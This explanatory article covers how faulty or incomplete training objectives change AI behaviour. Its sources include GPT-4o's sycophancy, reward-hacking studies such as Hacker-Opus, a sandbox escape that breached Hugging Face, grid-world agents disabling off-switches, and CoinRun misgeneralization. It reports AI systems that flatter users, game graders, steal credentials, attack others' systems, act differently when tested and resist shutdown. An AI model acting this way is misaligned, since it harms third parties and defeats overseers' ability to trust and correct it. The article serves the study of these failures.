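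These rewards were wrong on nearly every example, so the experiment provides little evidence about how quickly a rare error would have the same effect. One possible response to Google's accident is to hide the reasoning from every grader and then trust what it contains. The experiment weakens the case for this, because the reasoning may show no sign that the reward for the output is faulty.

### Too much weight on user ratings

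On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it agree with and praise almost anything its users wrote. This behaviour is called *sycophancy*. When one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and in May published an account of the failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

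According to Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's responses, and this reward overpowered the main ones during training. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning improves whichever part of a combined reward is easiest to raise.

The weight given to each part of the reward determines which answer training favours. Suppose the total reward is the main reward plus w times the user rating. An honest answer scores 1 on the main reward and 0.5 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. When w is 1, the honest answer scores higher, with 1.5 against 1.4. When w is 2, the flattering answer scores higher, with 2.2 against 2.0. The two are equal when w is about 1.33, so a modest increase past that point makes training favour the flattering answer, even though both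 rewards still measure the same things.

OpenAI released the model after it did well on the company's standard benchmarks and users who tried it in a trial preferred it. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both measured whether users liked the responses. Some expert testers said the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression before release.

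It is debatable whether this was a technical failure. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the code worked as written. The reward model learned from real ratings, and the software added up the rewards as instructed. If OpenAI's goal was to produce responses that people approve of in the moment, the update achieved it, and the fault lay in the goal. Users in the trial preferred the update, which supports this reading. The quick withdrawal doesn't rule it out, since a company might withdraw a model because of bad publicity.

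The failure is better read as technical. OpenAI described sycophancy as something it had missed, and it had kept other rewards because ratings alone did not capture what it wanted. Ratings were a proxy for helpfulness, and the combined reward gave them too much influence. In terms of the three levels of specification, the design differed from the ideal, although the code matched the design.

Chandna and colleagues distinguish this kind of training from the kind Wen's team studied. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say it has already done so in systems trained on user feedback. Paid raters work from instructions and can have the time and material to check an answer, while users who rate a response mid-conversation usually have neither and may just be pleased to hear that they are right.

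The type of error also affects how it could have been caught. A careful reader of the code could have found the missing story, the division by length or the faulty gradient before training began. Reading the code would not have shown that the weight on user ratings was too high, because that depended on how often people reward flattery and how readily the model learns to flatter. OpenAI could have found out only by measuring the trained model's sycophancy.

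## Can one faulty reward change behaviour elsewhere?

A developer may apply a reward only to certain tasks or settings, but training adjusts the same weights the model uses for everything it writes. A faulty reward in one setting can therefore change the model's behaviour in others. The best-documented case in a released product is a harmless habit of mentioning goblins that OpenAI's models developed over several versions.

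### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit of mentioning goblins back to at least November 2025. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 a few months later led to a second investigation.

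ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, was instructed to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

The instructions explained part of the difference. To check whether training also contributed, OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. If the words had no effect on the reward, this would have happened in about half of the datasets. The figure shows how consistently these responses scored higher, but not by how much.

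That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins grew by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if the mention rate with the instructions tripled from 0.78% to 2.34%, the rate without them would have risen from 0.01% to about 0.03%. That increase is tiny in absolute terms, but it affected people who had never chosen the Nerdy personality.

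OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could then strengthen the habit. The reward favoured a playful style, and some playful responses mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often during reinforcement learning. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate them. A model trained on these examples mentions goblins more readily, and its own responses may also become examples.

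The loop helps to explain why GPT-5.5 had the habit even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning examples often mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as suspiciously many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. When employees noticed the goblin references in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the company added an instruction to suppress them.

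OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, so its explanation is based on patterns in the data rather than a controlled comparison. But the patterns are consistent with each other, and nobody has offered a better explanation.

Goblins were also easy to filter out, because a program can search for the word. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that are harder to find. They compared Google's Gemini with the open model Olmo to learn why a Gemini model trained only by supervised fine-tuning was confused about dates and used blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits came largely from the teacher, the earlier model that had written the example responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, but deleting the prompts and their responses did not. This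 is possibly because the remaining examples still carried traces of the old teacher, while the new teacher's examples taught something else.

### From cheating on tasks to other misconduct

A model rewarded for cheating on tasks, for instance because the tests are faulty, may also behave badly in other ways. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces misconduct on unrelated tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in 2025 in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training runs. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found some of the same effect in models trained outside a company's production system.

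A later Anthropic experiment used a much larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be hackable. They then put this model, which they call Hacker-Opus, in simulations, some based on real incidents in which AI agents had attacked computer systems without permission.

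In one simulation, Hacker-Opus was told that it had access to the real internet and that nothing outside the exercise was a permitted target. It attacked another organisation's systems anyway, after describing them as real. In a second, it stole credentials, moved through a cluster of computers, looked for the answer key on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and tried to take over the grader. In a third, it found notes from an earlier agent, which had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus attacked the site to get the answers. Before this training, the same model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

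Hacker-Opus would also tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning was strongly focused on getting a high score. Yet it appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect reward beyond the current episode. The training seems to have taught the model to pursue the score by almost any means. This fault is narrower than general malice, but it is still dangerous in a model used mostly for scored tasks.

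Cheating can also spread from trivial cases to serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* (2025) describes 8,993 tasks written by a language model. The tasks vary in how much harm cheating would do and whether anyone is watching, and each prompt includes the method for calculating the reward. After fine-tuning on examples of cheating that did only minor harm, models cheated successfully far more often on tasks where cheating did serious harm. The increase was larger for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

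Some models needed no such training to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini each cheated on more than half of the tasks in which cheating required both causing serious harm and evading oversight. Five others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, did so on fewer than 10%, though these low rates may partly reflect models recognising that they were being tested.

### Why would a reward for one thing strengthen another?

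The leading explanation is that training strengthens whatever traits accompany rewarded outputs, including traits the designers never meant to reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) defines a *cognitive pattern* as "a computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions". A pattern, such as a fondness for certain words or a habit of working out what the grader wants, gains influence if it leads to outputs that earn reward.

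*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* provides some direct evidence for this view. It found that each of a model's ways of reasoning kept a fairly stable success rate during reinforcement learning, and that the model improved mainly because training changed how often it used each one.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) turns the idea into a formal framework called *trait selection decomposition*. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Apollo wants to replace verbal arguments about why traits spread with measurements of the training pressures behind them, and its researchers report that they verified the framework on different models and training pipelines.

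The general mathematics of selection, which is older than this framework, shows what such a pressure is. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the probability of every response by e^(η·r), where r is its reward and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let T be 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for any other. The trait's new rate is

(average of T·e^(η·r)) / (average of e^(η·r))

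For small η, e^(η·r) is close to 1 + η·r, so the rate changes by about

η · [average of T·r − (average of T)·(average of r)]

The part in square brackets is the *covariance* of the trait and the reward. If a fraction p of the responses have the trait, it equals

p·(1 − p)·(r_with − r_without)

where the last two terms are the average rewards of responses with and without the trait. A trait therefore becomes more common if the responses that have it earn more on average, whether or not the trait is the reason. A reward for playfulness can spread goblins simply because playful responses mention them more often.

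Small advantages in reward add up over training. If responses with a certain word always score slightly higher, each round of training might raise the word's odds by about 5%. At that rate, a word that starts in 1% of responses will be in about 60% of them after 100 rounds. But a trait with zero probability can't spread at all. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that reward can only act on motives the model tries out during training.

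The formula also suggests why cheating could spread beyond the task where the model learned it. Suppose that a model aims to do what the user asked in 90% of its attempts at a programming task, and aims for the highest score in the other 10%. Honest work passes the tests 40% of the time, and cheating, where possible, passes them 90% of the time.

| Training task | Passes when aiming to do what the user asked | Passes when aiming for the score | Covariance of score-seeking and reward |
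|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tests | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Tests that the model can cheat | 40% | 90% | 0.045 |
| The same tests, with cheating permitted | 90% | 90% | 0 |

When the tests are sound, training doesn't favour getting a high score over doing the task as intended. Faulty tests strengthen the aim of getting a high score, which the model can then pursue in any other task that has a grader. It can't pursue that aim in tasks without a grader, which would explain why Hacker-Opus behaved well in them.

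Other features of training, such as task diversity, may matter as much as the faulty tests. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking becomes more likely as the training tasks become more diverse, and enough diversity can make it dominant even if it starts out very rare. This makes sense if thinking about the grader helps on every kind of task, while other tricks work only on some.

Selection is probably only part of the explanation. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that if training only chose among the characters a model can already imitate, the model's reasoning should stay broadly human-like. Under strong reinforcement learning, that reasoning can instead become harder to read and less faithful to what the model does. The covariance still determines whether a new trait spreads once it has appeared, but it can't be used to predict which new traits will appear.

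### Permitting the cheating during training

The last row of the table covers *inoculation prompting*, in which developers ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn to do it unasked. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on cheating solutions, but changed the prompts to request code that works only on the given tests. Across four settings, the models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and lost little of the skill the training was meant to teach.

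They also found that prompts protect better when they bring out the behaviour more strongly before training. One explanation is that a model learns least from answers it was already likely to give. In a choice between two answers, imitation training pushes the model towards the example answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability of giving that answer. If the example answer is to cheat, and a prompt raises the model's probability of cheating from 1% to 90%, then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

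Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that permission to cheat makes training, including reinforcement learning, less likely to replace a model's aim of following its instructions with the aim of getting a high score. With that permission, a model that aims to follow its instructions can earn nearly as much reward as one that aims only for the score.

Inoculation prompting hides some traits without removing them. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) trained models on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in general. The training prompt described the models as "a malicious, evil assistant". After training, the models behaved well when they were given no special instructions or were asked to be helpful, honest and harmless. But the instruction "You are evil" easily made them malicious again, and "You write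 insecure code" did so to some degree. Even "You write secure code", which a developer might well write in good faith, had some effect.

Permission also doesn't fix the tests. A model can still earn full reward for a program that doesn't work, so developers lose some of the training's value even if the cheating never spreads.

### Artificial tasks, older models and later training

Much of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* acknowledges that its tasks are synthetic and similar in structure, so a model may have learned to cheat in one format and then recognised it elsewhere. When people checked the tasks, only 88% of those that allowed cheating worked reliably as intended. Hacker-Opus is stronger evidence because it was trained on environments that a company had built for real use. But its trainers chose environments they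 knew to be faulty, and they present the result as what might happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. The experiment doesn't show how much cheating an ordinary run can contain before the effect appears.

Hacker-Opus also shows that these results are not limited to small or outdated models. It is less clear whether ordinary reinforcement learning has the effect at all. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a July 2026 study found that reinforcement learning in production made models more inclined to seek reward. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave models synthetic documents describing what their grader liked and what someone else, such as the user, liked, then measured whom the models tried to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions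 from before and after its training with automatic checkers, and found no such effect. This was one person's course project, but it suggests that the result depends on the training. Olmo's tasks may have been less varied or harder to cheat on, although nobody has tested either explanation.

Later training may also remove most of the damage. Anthropic examined real cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found no single root cause, but it did find that what it calls biased reasoning had decreased from one production model to the next. It suspects that better training environments caused the decrease. This is encouraging, but Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Qi and colleagues likewise say that normal tests of behaviour give little sign that anything is wrong with Hacker-Opus. A developer who relied on such tests could easily conclude that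 further training had fixed a model when it had only made the misconduct rarer in tests.

Apollo Research ran into this difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before the model's release in September 2026. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41% to 51% of samples it mentioned that it might be in a test. Given this and the three days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

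## Can a correctly implemented objective still have unexpected effects?

Training can produce a system that does damage even when the program computes a sensible reward exactly as written and the simulator is accurate. This happens in three ways. The objective may leave out something people care about, so training doesn't reward the system for protecting it. The designers may not have built in limits on how the system pursues its task. Or the system may learn a different goal that earned the same reward in every training situation.

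### Concerns the objective leaves out

The cleaning robot described earlier gets a return of 2.47 for its three rooms whether or not it breaks the vase on the stairs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warns of such *side effects*: an objective covering one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects", and an agent may then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. If going around the vase takes one extra step, it delays the robot's later rewards by one step, so with any discount factor below 1, the best policy is to walk through the vase.

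Designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would need another for every other object in the house. Forbidding all irreversible changes would rule out tasks that require them. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out that a robot can avoid breaking a vase when it crosses a room but has to break eggs to make an omelette. They therefore reduce the reward by a penalty for changing the environment, so that a large enough reward can still justify a change.

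To use such a penalty, designers need a way to measure change. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which measures how much an action alters what the agent could still achieve. The designers supply some auxiliary rewards, R_1 to R_n, which need not have anything to do with the task. Q_i(s, a) is the best return the agent could get under R_i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent trains on R_AUP instead of the task reward R:

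PENALTY(s, a) = |Q_1(s, a) − Q_1(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_n(s, a) − Q_n(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Q_1(s, ∅) + … + Q_n(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The scale stops the penalty from depending on the size of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the robot could earn 10, 8 and 6 under three auxiliary rewards after doing nothing, and that it can earn the 6 only if the vase is intact. Walking through the vase changes the three values to 10, 8 and 0, so the penalty is 6 and the scale is 24. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the robot loses 0.67·6/24, or about 0.17. Walking around the vase might change the values to 9.9, 8.1 and 6, in which case the robot loses less than 0.01. If finishing the task earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.996, the extra step reduces that reward by only 0.004, so the robot goes around.

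Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids. In one, a crate stood between the agent and its goal, and an agent taking the shortest path would push the crate into a corner and never be able to get it out. The researchers drew the auxiliary rewards at random, so none was designed to protect the crate. With only five of these rewards, the agent reached its goal without trapping the crate. Trapping the crate makes many states of the grid unreachable, so it lowers the attainable return for many goals, probably including those the designers forgot to mention.

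The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off could increase what it can achieve by stopping them, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which revisits the method, likewise notes that penalizing any change reduces the incentive to preserve particular abilities.

The result also depends on what the agent's action is compared with. Krakovna and colleagues show that two natural choices can lead to unwanted behavior. When actions are compared with the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When they are compared with a world where the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt collects its reward and then puts the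 vase back on the belt to break. The formula above avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

However, that comparison can miss delayed effects. In another grid, the agent is switched off unless it disables the off-switch within its first two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch at once makes a return of 250 attainable. Doing nothing for one step still leaves 249 attainable, because the agent could disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on. The basic version of the agent failed this test. A version that predicts what would happen after several steps of doing nothing imposes a much larger penalty, but it needs a model of the environment and misses anything that happens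 after its last predicted step.

Too much caution can also stop the agent from finishing. In these grids, the episode ends at the goal, where every auxiliary return falls to 0. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

### Limits that are not part of the objective

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. They entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

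In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" and as going to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". It also quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who called the incident "possibly the first of its kind". In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that the models' actions were unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". By OpenAI's account, then, the agent pursued its assignment too single-mindedly, although the headline of Cameron's (2026) article in *Scientific American*, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, may suggest that it abandoned the assignment.

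OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill, not to have them attack another company. It had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in deployment and relied on the isolated environment to contain the models. A score that counts solved problems is just as high when the answers come from someone else's server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit". If only solutions count, an agent earns nothing by stopping and reporting that it is stuck.

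The case involves more than an omission. The check was also faulty, since a copied answer doesn't demonstrate the skill the test was meant to measure, and a flaw in other software caused the isolation to fail. But fixing the check and the software would still not have given the models a reason to stay out of other people's systems.

### A different goal that earns the same reward

In goal misgeneralization, the reward matches what the designers want, but the agent learns a different goal. The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and after 200 million steps on 100,000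 levels, the agent reached it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and went to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Both this study and the original found that the agent was not looking for the coin, although Armstrong's team scored the agent differently, and he and one other member worked for a company with its own remedy for the problem.

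To find out what the agent had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. Its value function had learned something different, since its estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, and having a coin in view made no detectable difference to them.

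A correct reward couldn't prevent this, because training adjusts the agent only through the rewards it receives. In every training level, an agent that reached the end also reached the coin. Any policy therefore had the same return under "get the coin" as under "get to the end", so training favoured neither goal. The two goals differed only in the test levels, where the agent was no longer learning.

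When several goals fit the training rewards equally well, the one the agent learns depends on the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler or offer more frequent success. In one of their mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went to the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful the agent still collected far more than it needed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a similar game and checked whether the agent earned low reward because it had lost its skill. The number of keys it carried suggested that it was still competently pursuing the wrong goal.

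A little evidence against the wrong goal can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it about 59% of the time when it is moved, always getting it would raise the average reward by only 0.02 · 0.41 · 10, or about 0.08 points out of 10. But the two goals no longer earned exactly the same reward, so training could favour the right one.

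DeepMind's agent that visited coloured spheres, described earlier, kept following a misleading partner even though its input included its past reward. In principle, it could have responded to the negative rewards by exploring. But it had never trained with a partner whose route lost reward, so it had never needed to stop following after a loss. It was also trained to predict where the partner was, which may have made following easier to learn, although it earned no explicit reward for this. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) explains that the researchers produced the failure unintentionally, during a project on how agents learn from each other.

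Continued learning does not necessarily prevent the damage. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was still bad at chopping, getting better always increased its reward. Once it was good enough, it cut down nearly all the trees, then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent cut down every tree, and no later learning could restore them. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent's improvement had created a situation it had not yet learned to handle.

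### The same failure in language models

A language model can misgeneralize from a few examples, without any reinforcement learning. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's model Gopher ten examples of working out expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example included questions to get the values of two unknowns before the answer. When they gave Gopher 6 + 2, it responded with "What's 6?"

More recent experiments reproduce the CoinRun result with current training methods. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or by choosing A. On test problems with the options shuffled, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82%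 to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time, up from 26%.

The models retained at least some of their mathematical ability. In about 66% of test problems, Qwen2.5-3B's written reasoning supported the right answer but the model chose a wrong one, according to another model acting as judge. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number in the reasoning, put this at 19%. The bias toward option A also spread to other subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A in 77% of 50 general-knowledge questions, compared with 27% without the biased training. Given a choice between a harmful act and honest work, it chose the harmful act 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single question, but swapping the options shows that the model chose by position rather than content.

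Larger Qwen models mostly did not learn the shortcut, although size alone did not predict which models would. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers fixed some models. Others recovered less fully, and two of the three retrained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

Training a model on one kind of task can reduce its accuracy to zero on an identical task with a different label. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained a small model to respond as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to 0, because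 the model had learned to respond as Alice nearly every time.

In a version with years as labels, training on tasks from 2025 improved performance on those tasks but not on ones from 2026 or 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 still did not improve performance on those from 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on the latest tasks would improve its performance on those tasks but not on the next year's. Because the researchers planted these behaviours, the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, not that ordinary training produces it. Most of the other examples are also artificial. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of theirs to fail, so these examples give little idea of how common the problem is in practice.

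### Is an omission a specification error?

Langosco and colleagues distinguish misgeneralization from a misspecified reward by how much reward the system earns. If the reward is misspecified, a system can behave badly and still score well, like the robot that breaks the vase. The agent that runs past the coin scores badly on the reward it was trained with, so the fault is in what it learned.

This test requires knowing what the reward would have been, which is not always possible. Shah and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained on human ratings, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. If raters would have scored this answer poorly, the model had misgeneralized from harmless questions. But OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the answer, in which case the ratings rewarded the wrong thing.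 One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters would have disagreed.

On a broader view, all these cases are specification errors, because a complete specification would have included whatever was missing. Krakovna and colleagues call a reward misspecified if it fails to penalize disruption, and the 2020 article on specification gaming counts the training environment as part of the specification. On this view, the designers should have penalized broken vases, ruled out entering other companies' systems, and put the coin in different places. Some known fixes support this view. Moving a few coins helped greatly, and the developers of the sphere-visiting agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

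The opposing view is that no finite specification can include everything. Turner and colleagues argue that designers can't be expected to list every relevant constraint. Krakovna and colleagues connect side effects to the *frame problem* from early AI research. The problem is that describing what an action changes doesn't specify what it leaves unchanged, and nobody can list everything that stays the same.

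Training data has a similar limit. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she prefers. The absence of a pandemic was one of many conditions that stayed the same throughout its training. Twenty such yes-or-no conditions would have over a million combinations, and the training would have covered only one.

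The fixes are weak evidence against this second view, because researchers usually found them after seeing the failure or deliberately creating it. They show that people can repair a known omission, not that they could have listed it in advance. But the second view is too strong if it means designers must name every concern separately. Attainable utility preservation can be written in three lines, and it protected a crate without a rule about crates, though it failed to protect an off-switch. A short general rule can therefore cover many concerns that nobody named, but the evidence gives no reason to expect it to cover all of them.

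Filling every gap could also rule out unexpected solutions that designers hope for. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players at first suspected the operator had misplaced the stone for move 37. They had learned to play that kind of move on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. A penalty for breaking with convention could have prevented the move. AlphaGo's designers could safely reward only winning, because no move in Go can damage anything outside the game. In a house or on a computer network, a system with the same freedom could damage the vase or other people's servers.

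## Would a more capable system notice the mistake and do what was meant?

People often argue that a more intelligent system would see its designers' mistake and do what they meant. Researchers have debated this since 2006, at first about hypothetical superintelligences. Language models now provide some evidence, because they understand instructions well but still sometimes break them.

### The smiling faces

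In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to make superintelligent machines care about people. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as innate values, rewarding them for human happiness and punishing them for unhappiness.

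Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example in the essay that distinguished technical from philosophical failure. A network trained on smiling faces might also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence with such a network as its values might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. Hibbard objected that a machine that powerful would recognise faces better than people do, and no person would mistake a smiley for a human being.

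In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a machine does not receive its code as instructions that it can reject if they look wrong: "The AI *is* the code." While the machine is too weak to make molecular smileys, its trainers have no chance to teach it that such smileys don't count. Once it can make them, the trainers' frowns are too few to outweigh a galaxy of smileys.

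In *Re: Two draft papers*, his reply nine days later, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario inconsistent because it assumed a machine clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to recognise a human. His 2004 version had also dropped the hard-wiring, and the machine would instead keep learning what human happiness is, with people's agreement as the reward. He argued that because people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human, a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this too.

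The two disagreed about what intelligence provides. Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a face, but said this ability doesn't determine which one it counts as happiness. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, labelled as happiness, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled as not happiness. "Human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit these labels perfectly. A system can't use more computing power to work out which was meant, because that information is in the trainers' heads. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun had the same problem.

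Hibbard's 2004 version provides some of that information, since people can reject a smiley when the machine shows them one. But something still has to measure their agreement, and Yudkowsky suggested that the machine might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people who agree.

### Would it stop and check?

Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, agrees with Hibbard. His main example is a machine meant to make people happy that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. If a person proposed this, everyone else would take it as a sign of insanity, so Loosemore finds it incoherent to call the machine superintelligent. Elsewhere he argues that a machine so confused about one instruction would be confused about much else, and would never have become powerful.

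Loosemore also proposed checking code as a safeguard, which would make the machine ask its programmers whenever its plans seemed to differ from what they intended. Yudkowsky had considered such code in 2011 and thought it was a very good idea, but warned that a machine built to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why the machine wouldn't check with them first.

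Whether a more capable system would do what was meant depends on how its designers write the approval check. If the system is built to maximize its programmers' approval, it can do so by rewiring them to approve. If it must instead get their approval before every action, it has to ask before rewiring them, and they will refuse. Loosemore is right that designers could choose the second design. They would still have to specify what counts as approval, for example when the system has described its plan misleadingly, because intelligence alone doesn't give a system the right specification.

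Loosemore objects more broadly that these scenarios assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a machine never doubts its own conclusions. He argues that a system as intelligent as its creators would know that its reasoning can go wrong and that its concepts are imprecise. He expected minds built from many weak constraints, like human ones, to take context into account rather than follow one formula to an absurd end. This is a good reason to expect such a machine to correct its mistaken beliefs, but it could fill the galaxy with smileys without having any. It could know exactly what its designers wanted and still act on the reward they gave it.

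Replying to an earlier version of Loosemore's argument, Rob Bensinger argued that intelligence gives a machine an accurate picture of what people want but doesn't make its goal depend on that picture. He added that programmers must write the goal while the machine is still too simple to understand "do what I mean". By the time it understands, it will evaluate any proposed change to its goal by the goal it already has. Telling it to adopt better values once it is clever enough doesn't help, he argued, because the programmers would need code that identifies the better values, which is the problem they started with.

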